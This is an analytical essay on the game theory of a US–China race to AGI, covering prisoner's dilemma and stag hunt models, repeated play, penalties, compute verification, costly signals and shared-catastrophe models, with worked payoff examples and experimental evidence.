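Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, turned the debate into a small model for the American research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it gets a payoff of A. The other gets B, which is smaller but still positive because it can adopt the technology later. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or war.

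The remaining quantity, x, is the chance that a cautious country gets there first if its rival accelerates. It lies between zero and one half. When both choose the same pace, each has an even chance. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country stays at baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

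Subtracting down the right-hand column gives fear, P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B). This is the extra chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first, and it is always positive. The danger c drops out, because the rival's acceleration has already incurred it. Subtracting down the left-hand column gives greed, T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

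and if the inequality runs the other way it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the payoffs of a stag hunt.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, which is worth a quarter of the difference between A and B, or 2. If c is 1, the gain outweighs the danger. A larger c or a larger x changes the game.

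| c | x | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.25 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| 1 | 0.40 | 5.8 | 6 | 5 | 4.2 | Stag hunt |

The title of RAND's report names only the prisoner's dilemma, although the stag hunt follows from the same formula. The report doesn't estimate the four quantities, so it gives no reason to think that either game is more likely.

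Chicken can't occur in this model. Greed equals fear minus c, so a country that has greed must also have fear whenever c is positive. (The report's appendix suggests that chicken could arise if caution made a country likelier to be first and coming second were better than coming first, but these reversals cancel out and fear remains.) Chicken is impossible because the model assumes that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one, which corresponds to q1 = q2 in the model of a bid for control. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger.

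In their model of racing, if the winner entrenches itself, A becomes W and B becomes −L, and the condition for a prisoner's dilemma is (0.5 − x)(W + L) > c. Dreading the rival more, which means a larger L, increases greed here, whereas in the model of the bid L affected only fear. This is because two countries at the baseline pace are still racing, and each has an even chance of ending up under the other, so a country that dreads its rival has reason to speed up even if it is sure the rival won't. If both countries instead refrain from seeking control, neither runs that risk. An agreement to go slower may therefore leave a strong temptation to cheat, though outsiders may find it easier to check how fast a country is building AI than what it intends to do with it.

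### Repeated play

Rivals who meet again and again can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each holds back until the other seeks control, and then seeks control in every later round, a strategy known as grim trigger. In Clifton's version of the game, restraint is worth 1 more per round than mutual control-seeking. A cheat gets 2 more in the round when it cheats and nothing extra afterwards. If there is always a probability δ of another round, continued restraint is worth 1/(1 − δ), which beats 2 when δ is above one half. In general, if g is the gain from cheating (T − R) as a multiple of R − P, restraint can last when

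δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

The threat of punishment fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both players cheat. Since they will cheat in the last round whatever happens, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Laboratory subjects behave roughly as this theory predicts after some practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, covering 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma and 2,415 people. By the seventh game, 49% of subjects cooperated in the opening round if δ was high enough for grim trigger to work, and 14% if it wasn't. In the first game, the figures were 51% and 34%, so people mainly learned to stop cooperating when δ was too low.

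Even where restraint could last, about half the subjects didn't try it. One reason is the loss from holding back while the other player cheats, which Dal Bó and Fréchette call ℓ and measure as P − S divided by R − P. This loss doesn't appear in the condition above, but it made subjects less cooperative. Dal Bó and Fréchette also consider a stricter condition, δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ), under which a player does well to start with grim trigger even if the other has a 50% chance of cheating from the outset. In Clifton's game, g and ℓ are both 1, so the required δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. If ℓ were 9, it would be about 0.91. Rivals who could permanently lose their independence have a very large ℓ, so they might not risk restraint even where repetition made it possible.

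In all of these experiments, the victim of a cheat could keep playing. A player that has locked in control can't be punished in later rounds, and it keeps its gain for as long as its control lasts, so a longer future can make cheating more attractive. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) tested this with 72 students, who played in pairs for 100 points a round. If both agreed to split the points, each received 50 in every round but spent 30 on arms. If either chose to fight, a random draw picked the winner. The fight destroyed 30 points, but from the next round on the winner took all 100 and no longer needed arms.

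| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from fighting | Choices to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% |

The cost of arms accounts for this result. If keeping the peace had required no spending on arms, splitting would have been worth 15 points more than fighting, regardless of the game's length. Rivals could therefore make a bid for permanent control less tempting by finding cheaper ways to protect themselves from each other.

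Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* found a similar pattern when bargaining strength was about to shift from one player to the other. The more likely the game was to continue, the more often bargaining broke down. The declining player has reason to fight while it still can, because the rising player can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. A compounding lead in AI would cause this kind of shift.

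### A race that ends when AGI arrives

Abraham and colleagues include a repeated version of their model that ends when AGI arrives. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability p. If it does not, the countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress: C each if both stay at baseline, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. When AGI arrives, they receive the payoffs of the one-round game.

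If each country fixes its pace at the start, mutual caution is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

The square brackets contain greed from the one-round game. Greed is positive in a prisoner's dilemma, so caution has to yield a higher payoff than acceleration while the countries wait. In the example where greed is 1, C must exceed F by 0.11 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and by 1 if the chance is 50%. Commercial pressure may well make this harder to achieve. Miles Brundage, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security.

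Threats make caution easier to sustain. If acceleration by either country causes both to accelerate from then on, the condition becomes

(p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) + c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

When returns along the way don't depend on the pace, so that C, D and F are equal, this reduces to c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). A country that cheats gains a head start only if AGI arrives before the other country responds, which happens with probability 1 − p. It loses c either way, because it has set off a dangerous race that will last until AGI arrives. In the prisoner's dilemma with c = 1, caution can last if p is above one half.

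A round here is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. Faster detection shortens the round and raises p, while progress towards AGI lowers p. Abraham and colleagues keep p constant and list this among their model's limitations. This limitation matters a great deal. If both countries could foresee a date on which restraint would certainly collapse, the threat would stop deterring them before that date too, as it does in a game with a known last round.

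### How large a penalty must be, and when it must come

Since nobody can punish a permanent winner, a penalty has to arrive before the bid succeeds. If others detect the bid in time with probability d and then impose a penalty, a player that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same when

d × penalty > T − R.

In the model of the bid, the prisoner's dilemma had W = 1, D = 9 and a 5% risk of catastrophe, so T − R was 0.5. With a 50% chance of timely detection, the penalty needed to deter a bid is at least 1, the whole value of permanent control. Sanctions that work slowly deter little, because a bidder that wins can lift them.

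This calculation assumes that the bid goes ahead even if it is detected. If detection allows others to stop the bid, leaving the bidder with its previous share, the condition becomes d × penalty > (1 − d)(T − R).

| Chance of timely detection | Penalty needed if the bid continues | Penalty needed if others also stop the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.06 |

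The chance of detection depends on verification, the technical and institutional means of checking that a rival keeps an agreement. The power to stop a bid barely reduces the penalty needed when detection is unlikely, but reduces it by nine tenths when the chance of detection is 90%.

Some players may be impossible to deter. For a player that values its present share highly, a penalty of 1 is severe but only a ninth as bad as a catastrophe. For another player, a catastrophe might be only as bad as winning is good, so that W and D are both 1. At the same 5% risk, this player's T − R is 0.9, and with a 50% chance of detection the penalty would have to be 1.8 to deter it, nearly twice as bad as a catastrophe. If the worst available threat is as bad as a catastrophe, the chance of detection has to be above 90% to deter this player.

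A penalty may also have to remove fear. In the first example P − S is also 0.5, so an expected penalty just above 0.5 removes both motives, provided it falls on every bidder, including one that acts because its rival already has. An outside power might punish every bidder in this way. If only the rival can punish, a player that expects the rival to seek control faces no penalty beyond the contest it would have entered anyway. That kind of enforcement removes greed but not fear, so the game becomes a stag hunt.

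Fred Iklé examined the same problem in nuclear arms control. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if the violator fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He considered the reaction of world opinion, the political response of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. Restoration alone is a weak deterrent, because a violator that would lose only its illicit gain has little reason not to try. Four decades later, Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still called this the fundamental question about compliance.

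### The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme was detected late and drew no adequate penalty. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the United States announced the end of its own offensive programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stockpiles. Britain proposed a treaty with on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a text without it. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme. The programme became illegal when the treaty came into force in 1975. It grew to 40 to 50 facilities, including plants that could start producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

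In October 1989, more than 14 years after the breach began, the director of a major Soviet facility defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme, without success. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the responsible military officials in their posts. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

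Greed seems a more likely motive for the breach than fear. American agencies had used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its own work, which might have given the Soviet leadership a defensive motive. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that this story didn't affect the decision, though he left open what the leadership wanted the weapons for. If American restraint made no difference to the decision, more reassurance wouldn't have helped.

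Abraham and colleagues cite the convention as an example of adversaries restraining themselves because they recognised a shared danger. That description fits the United States, which gave up its weapons before there was a treaty, much better than it fits the Soviet Union. The West could survive Soviet cheating because the weapons weren't decisive. Soviet delivery systems couldn't reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months could settle a contest over superintelligence, a breach hidden for even one year might be impossible to remedy.

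### Who could restrain a great power

No court or police force has authority over the great powers, and their nuclear weapons limit what anyone else can do to them. North Korea's success in resisting American pressure counts against enforcement as well as conquest, because an arsenal that would protect a loser from the winner's rule would also protect a cheat from punishment. The rival could resort to sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that the United States and China would both choose sabotage in a one-round game, although mutual cooperation would bring more growth.

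In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel. They think AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to pry into each country's military and economic secrets. The cartel would require military systems to be distinguishable from civilian ones, for instance through watermarks or distinct hardware, and would exclude companies that refused from lucrative markets. That might well discipline a company. But a state that expected to rule permanently would care little about losing some trade, and the states strong enough to run the cartel are also the most likely to seek permanent rule.

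Controls on chips and computing power make a bid less likely to succeed, which reduces the need for an enormous penalty. A few companies, above all Nvidia, dominate the chip supply. In RAND's model, a chip shortage would make acceleration less effective and so bring x closer to one half. Raising x from 0.25 to 0.40 turned the prisoner's dilemma above into a stag hunt.

This works less well when the target can easily find substitutes. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that American export controls wouldn't keep China out of the race. He estimated that Nvidia's chips gave only two to three times more performance for the money than Huawei's, and he expected China to build power plants faster than the United States. He also thought China could steal the key algorithms, or even finished models, from poorly protected American laboratories.

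Export controls of this kind also restrain only one side. They make a Chinese bid harder but leave the United States free to make its own, with a better chance of success, which gives China more to fear. To restrain both countries, controls would have to limit American computing power too, and someone other than the American government would need to be able to cut it off.

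## The stag hunt and assurance

Two rivals that would each rather keep a truce than break it need good reason to trust each other, but they don't need anyone to punish cheats. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China are in this position over superintelligence.

### Why winning might not pay

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, that governments understand what is at stake, and that governments care most about their own survival. They take these assumptions from the case for racing and don't defend them.

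Like Aschenbrenner, they expect a state that is falling behind to consider attacking first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. The leader could avoid an attack only if its rivals didn't grasp what superintelligence meant, if it could hide the project, or if the rivals expected to win. But rivals that didn't grasp this wouldn't be racing, and a project of this size would be hard to hide. Rivals that expected to win would have to be so close behind that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Good security wouldn't solve the problem either, because rivals that can't keep pace by stealing the research have more reason to attack.

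The winner might also lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it more likely. Rivals could match gradual progress, so a decisive lead probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, which leaves little time to develop new methods of control.

If the winner keeps control of the system, the few people in charge of it will have the same advantage over their own country's legislature, courts and army as over foreign powers. A race to prevent foreign lock-in could therefore end in lock-in at home. The people in charge may not mind that outcome, so leaders and citizens can have different payoffs.

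Several moderate risks can add up to a large one. If war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home each had an independent 5% chance of ruining the winner, the combined risk would be about 14%. But the case for a stag hunt depends even more on what we assume about states' motives. A state that wants only to survive gains almost nothing by dominating a rival that is holding back, so its W is close to zero and even a small risk of catastrophe removes its greed. This is a fair reply to advocates of racing who say their aims are purely defensive, but it doesn't apply to a government that wants to rule the world for its own sake.

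Katzke and Futerman illustrate the stag hunt with payoffs of 10 each if both countries hold back and 1 each if both build superintelligence. If only one builds, the builder presumably gets 2 and the other country 0, since their text says a country should build if its rival does. Their table, read in the usual order, reverses these two payoffs. That would make the game harmony, because holding back would be better whatever the rival did.

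### How much risk removes greed

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* arrives at a stag hunt without assuming that states want only to survive. Its model works like the earlier model of a bid for control, with a payoff of zero for mutual restraint and even odds of winning if both sides compete, but the choice is whether to build superintelligence. The catastrophe, which the post calls doom, is that the winner loses control of its AI. The probability of doom, q, is the same whether one side builds or both do. The post also assumes that W equals L, and that only the winner's AI matters because the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one.

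Greed therefore disappears, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, when

q > W/(W + D).

The crossover is at 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't work unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. In this model, the crossover would be at 50% only if doom were exactly as bad as winning is good.

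The post's author thinks the heads of the leading AI companies should accept that cooperation is possible, since Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of doom at 10% or more. But which game someone is in also depends on how bad they consider doom compared with how good they consider winning. A person who puts the risk at 10% and considers doom five times as bad as winning is good would still build, because building is the better bet until the risk reaches about 17%.

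One commenter on the post suggested that W might be as large as D or larger, since the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe for its own values. The commenter doubted that real decision-makers reason in this utilitarian way, but added that superintelligence could also save a leader from dying of old age. The post's author replied that most decision-makers, at least in government, aren't considering life extension either, although the heads of AI companies might be. The commenter answered that leaders would start considering it around the time they started taking extinction seriously.

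This exchange matters more for lock-in than for AI policy in general. Even if most officials have modest ambitions, the people most likely to seek permanent control are those who value it most. If W were twice D, greed would persist until the risk of catastrophe reached 67%.

Grace (2026) makes a related point without algebra in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. The companies and countries involved are plainly racing, but going faster isn't necessarily good for them, even by selfish standards.

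### How confident a player must be

Removing greed isn't enough, because a player that prefers restraint may still seek control if it doubts its rival. Suppose it thinks the rival will hold back with probability b. It can then expect bR + (1 − b)S from holding back and bT + (1 − b)P from seeking control. Holding back is better if b(R − T) is larger than (1 − b)(P − S), which means that

b > (P − S)/[(P − S) + (R − T)].

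A player needs more confidence that its rival will hold back the more it would lose by holding back alone (P − S), and less the more it would lose by breaking a truce (R − T). In the earlier stag hunt, with W = L = 1, D = 9 and catastrophe risks of 20% and 25%, P − S is 0.35 and R − T is 1, so the player needs to be only 26% sure that its rival will hold back. If the rival's permanent rule would be as bad as a catastrophe, so that L is 9, P − S rises to 3.75 and the required confidence rises to 79%.

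The LessWrong post correctly notes that L does not affect where its model changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. But once the game is a stag hunt, L strongly affects whether players would risk holding back. The table applies the formula to that model, with W = 1 and D = 9.

| Risk of catastrophe | Confidence needed if L = 1 | Confidence needed if L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
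| 12% | 81% | 96% |
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |

At the crossover, a player has nothing to lose by cheating, so it would be willing to hold back only if it were certain its rival would too. Even at a risk of 12%, where the game is a stag hunt, it needs to be 81% sure that its rival will hold back, or 96% sure if it dreads the rival's rule. Rivals just past the crossover therefore face a problem almost as hard as a prisoner's dilemma.

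Katzke and Futerman think the required confidence is low because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. With the corrected payoffs, it is 1/9, or about 11%. But another example in their paper requires much more confidence. In that example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

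The two answers differ because being left behind is only slightly worse than a race in the payoff table, but as bad as extinction in the example. The example is closer to the paper's premise that states put survival first and treat being at a rival's mercy as the worst case.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, concludes that states will tolerate less perfect verification when the consequences of racing are worse. This holds for consequences that affect everyone, but not for those that affect only the loser. In the LessWrong model, with a 20% risk and L = 1, doubling D from 9 to 18 cuts the required confidence from 44% to 22%. Raising L from 1 to 9 instead increases it to 80%. Warnings about what superintelligence would let the winner do can therefore make a stag hunt harder to solve,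 while warnings about losing control of it make it easier.

### Whether promises help

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise of restraint, the simplest way to reassure a rival, may carry no information. In his example, two players get 9 each if both hold back and 7 each if both seek control. If only one seeks control, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. A player that intends to seek control still wants the other to hold back, because it then gets 8 instead of 7. A player will therefore promise restraint whatever it intends to do, so a sensible rival will ignore the promise.

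The objection applies whenever T is larger than P. This is true of bids for permanent control, since anyone planning one would like its rivals to stand aside. In the stag hunt above, T is −1 and P is −2.25. The objection doesn't apply to the version of the stag hunt in which a hare hunter's catch is unaffected by what others do, because a hare hunter then has no reason to mislead anyone.

Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested the objection on 162 people in Barcelona. They played ten rounds, changing partners, for payoffs much like Aumann's. Each player got 90 pesetas if both cooperated and 70 if neither did. A lone defector got 80, and a lone cooperator got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. To cooperate, a player who cared only about money needed to be at least 67% to 88% sure that the other would, again depending on the version. In some sessions, one player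 in each pair first sent a written note stating his or her intended choice.

| Version | Notes promising cooperation | Choices to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no notes | – | 35% |
| Stag hunt, note before the sender's choice | 95% | 91% |
| Stag hunt, note after the sender's choice | 82% | 47% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, note before the choice | 79% | 10% |

Promises worked very well in the stag hunt if the sender had yet to choose, even though Aumann's argument implies they should have been useless. In the prisoner's dilemma, people made nearly as many promises and broke most of them. Promises in the stag hunt had much less effect when everyone knew the sender had already chosen, and the results were then statistically indistinguishable from those without messages. Groups varied widely in this version. In one, every promise led the receiver to cooperate, whereas in others cooperation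 collapsed.

A rival that may already have a secret AI programme resembles a player who sends a message after choosing a move. Its promise not to seek control is then a claim about what it has already done, and a rival with such a programme has a strong incentive to make that claim falsely.

Other experiments give Aumann more support. Charness describes one by Cooper and colleagues in which T equalled P. Pairs never cooperated without messages, but they did so 53% of the time if one player could announce an intention and 90% of the time if both could. Clark, Kay and Sefton then used a game in which T was larger than P. Both players could send messages, and 81% of the messages promised cooperation, but people cooperated only 42% of the time, compared with 77% when the researchers repeated the earlier game. The required confidence was also higher in the new game, at 88% instead of 80%, so the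 incentive to lie may not account for the whole difference.

The formula for confidence is a reasonable but rough guide to behaviour. In *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021) combined eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one. People chose the stag more often when it was "risk-dominant", which in these games means that a player does better on average by choosing it if the other player has a 50% chance of choosing it too. But behaviour still varied a great deal, and risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for people to cooperate.

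### More players, less trust

Trust is harder when one defector among many can ruin the result. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), students chose a level of effort from 1 to 7. In each round, a student's pay rose by 20 cents for each level of the group's lowest effort and fell by 10 cents for each level of their own. Everyone got $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10.

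*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) summarises experiments in which 72% of students in groups of 14 to 16 were choosing the lowest effort within ten rounds. When the same students played in fixed pairs, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Pairs that changed every round showed no clear trend.

The payoffs were the same in large groups and pairs. To choose the highest effort over the lowest, a player needs to be more than 50% sure that nobody else will choose the lowest. If each other person is 90% reliable and chooses independently, the chance that everyone else cooperates is 90% in a pair but only 23% in a group of 15. A treaty between two governments against locking in control is therefore easier to trust than a promise of restraint from every state, company and faction that might attempt it. Concentrating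 advanced AI in a few hands would make trust easier, but it would also leave fewer rivals able to stop an attempt.

Unlike students, states make decisions through groups of people, which might help them coordinate. *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* reports experiments with 1,101 participants in which teams of three coordinated much more efficiently than individuals did. The teams were small and their members had no careers or factions to protect, so the result may not carry over to governments.

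In another part of the students' experiment, high effort cost nothing, and by the fifth round 96% chose the highest level. When the cost returned, cooperation collapsed again, and within five rounds 84% chose the lowest. The students had not learned from the earlier rounds who would cooperate when it was risky. Rivals in AI may likewise learn little about each other from agreements that require no sacrifice.

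### What verification can offer

Verification lets a player hold back at first and still respond if its rival cheats. Suppose it would detect a rival's bid with probability d, early enough to do as well as if it had made its own bid from the start. It then suffers the loss P − S only when detection fails, so it needs an initial confidence of

(1 − d)(P − S)/[(1 − d)(P − S) + (R − T)].

In the stag hunt with catastrophe risks of 20% and 25%, this gives:

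| Chance of timely detection | Confidence needed if L = 1 | Confidence needed if L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 79% |
| 50% | 15% | 65% |
| 90% | 3% | 27% |

These figures support Katzke and Futerman's view that verification doesn't have to be perfect, but a state that dreads its rival still needs good verification. The calculation also assumes no false alarms. False alarms are dangerous in a stag hunt because a player that wrongly believes its rival has cheated will make its own bid, and the rival will then have to respond.

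Computing power is the most promising thing to verify, because chips are physical and easier to control than data or algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines ways to locate a country's AI chips, check that nobody is using known chips for a large training run, and confirm that model evaluations are authentic. Agreements could set a threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that inspectors would then have to verify everything above the threshold. The paper covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether someone could break the rules with consumer graphics cards.

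In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states couldn't yet verify compliance with rules about the computations in each other's data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training across many small data centres and that better algorithms would quickly reduce the computing power needed.

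Inspection can itself be a threat. A state that opens its data centres may reveal military secrets, and one that keeps them closed can't prove its restraint. The scheme that Harack and colleagues propose for avoiding this choice works in stages:

1. Special hardware in a country's data centres records cryptographic commitments, which act as fingerprints of its computations without revealing their content.
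2. The country later brings the underlying data to a secure, neutral data centre that both sides oversee.
3. Software that both sides have inspected confirms that the data match the fingerprints and tests whether the computations followed the rules.
4. The other side sees only the result.

The inspecting side can keep its test questions secret too, which stops the other from preparing for them.

Parts of the verification this would require already work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data without revealing the data to each other. Such checks can use the secure computing features of recent Nvidia chips. But manufacturers designed those features for commercial use, and Harack warns against assuming that they would withstand a determined attack by the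 United States or China.

A country could also pass every check on the computations it declares while running others in secret. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way for the operator of a computing cluster to prove that it ran nothing undeclared, without either side having to trust the other's chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current a chip draws as evidence of what it is doing. The data came from an Nvidia H200 chip and include training hidden inside workloads declared as ordinary service to users.

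Most of the mechanisms best suited to verifying a treaty between many states still need research or are speculative, while those already in use would contribute little. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this a readiness gap. If a decisive lead in AI could emerge before the verification technology was ready, rivals would have to rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

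Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they want to control only superintelligence. Building it would require enormous data centres visible to satellites, and neither country's economy depends on it yet, so inspectors would have less reason to examine other uses of AI. They concede that this would change if developers could train it in scattered locations or with much less computing power.

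Monitoring training also can't detect every route to lock-in. A leader who replaced soldiers and police with existing AI systems might not need another large training run. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable today and expect only limited improvement after five years of work, because states are secretive about how their weapons operate.

### Costly signals and small steps

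A rival can also show its intentions by doing something that a player seeking control would refuse to do. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how states build trust through these costly signals and used them to explain the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade the West would hardly have given up those forces.

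A signal of reassurance is convincing only if sending it would hurt a greedy player more than an honest one. Suppose both players will seek control unless one of them reassures the other. An honest player gains R − P by reassuring its rival, and a greedy one gains T − P by deceiving it. If they value a contest equally, the greedy player gains more, because for it T exceeds R. It would then accept any loss that the honest player would accept, so a signal that hurts both equally can't tell them apart, however expensive it is. The surest way to send a convincing signal is to give up some of the means of winning. A state could shut down a data centre large enough to train a decisive system, or let its rival station inspectors there. Either would be much more convincing than spending the same money on a joint research institute.

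Even a convincing signal may cover only one kind of threat. While Gorbachev was withdrawing tanks, his government was still running its secret biological weapons programme. Similarly, a state that dismantled its largest training centre could keep a programme elsewhere or seek control with AI it had already built.

Giving up the means of winning is dangerous if the rival doesn't reciprocate, so states may prefer small steps. Katzke and Futerman expect trust to reinforce itself once each side has seen the other keep an agreement for a while. The students in fixed pairs fit this pattern, since each could learn about the same partner from round to round.

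Suppose the players in the stag hunt with L = 9 could split their decision into ten steps, each worth a tenth of the payoffs, and that once either cheated, both would seek control at every later step. If two players that held back at the first step could rely on each other afterwards, each would need to be only about 7% sure at the start that the other would hold back, instead of 79%. The threshold falls because a player that held back and was cheated would lose little, while one that cheated early would lose all the later benefits of restraint.

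Cooperating in small steps works only if no single step is decisive. A country can reduce its stock of missiles one by one and stop if the other side cheats. But if a few months of secret work on superintelligence could win permanent control, one undetected breach might be decisive, and the players would again need close to the full 79%. Small steps are therefore most useful early, while each side could still recover from being cheated.

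## Whether a shared catastrophe restrains rivals

The case for assurance assumes that rivals who fear a catastrophe enough will prefer mutual restraint. The model by Abraham and colleagues and the one in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* both become stag hunts once the danger is large enough, and in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* states pause if they think a catastrophe would be harmful enough. David Tan, a finance scholar at Macquarie University, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026). In his model, the risk of a catastrophe that would strike both rivals does not slow their race, however severe the catastrophe would be.

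### Why the catastrophe cancels out

Two players are developing AGI, and each chooses when to deploy it. Safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe over time, with diminishing returns. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of AGI that works as intended, I the cost of deploying it, q the chance of catastrophe, and s the follower's share of V. D is again each player's loss in a catastrophe.

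| | Expected payoff when the leader deploys |
|---|---|
| Leader | (1 − q)(1 − s)V − qD − I |
| Follower | (1 − q)sV − qD |

The term qD appears in both rows because a catastrophe hits the follower as hard as the leader. It therefore drops out when a player compares the two roles, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. Leading is better than following if

V > I/[(1 − q)(1 − 2s)].

This is the preemption threshold. The leader's own expected payoff is positive only above a second threshold, which Tan calls the survival threshold:

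V > (I + qD)/[(1 − q)(1 − s)].

In the "suicide region" between the two, each player would rather deploy than let the other do so, even though it expects to lose by deploying.

Suppose the winner takes everything (s = 0), I = 1, q = 20% and D = 9. The preemption threshold is then 1.25 and the survival threshold is 3.5. If V = 2, the leader expects −1.2 and the follower −1.8. Both would get 0 if nobody deployed, but each deploys to avoid being the follower. Doubling D to 18 leaves the preemption threshold at 1.25 and raises the survival threshold to 5.75. This prevents no deployments, and it widens the range of V over which players deploy at an expected loss.

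Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar trap in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

### Fear without greed

In the earlier model of a bid for control, D likewise has no effect on fear if a second bid adds no danger, but a larger D reduces greed. Tan's preemption threshold compares leading with following, so it concerns fear. The models in which restraint is possible also include greed.

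Tan's suicide region is a stag hunt if both players can still hold back. Suppose that when both rush to deploy, each has an even chance of leading, and only the leader incurs I. With V at 2 and D at 9, R is 0, T is −1.2, P is −1.5 and S is −1.8. Each player does better to deploy if its rival is about to, but both would prefer that neither did. The region grows with D because prisoner's dilemmas turn into stag hunts. With V at 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when D is 9 and a stag hunt when D is 18. Tan's algebra therefore agrees with that of the more hopeful models.

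His conclusion differs because he assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. He notes that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins. He contrasts his case with a nuclear standoff, where a country that waits can expect a payoff of about zero because the threat of retaliation keeps the peace. Under that assumption, the threshold for a first strike rises with D and has the same formula as the survival threshold with s set to 0.

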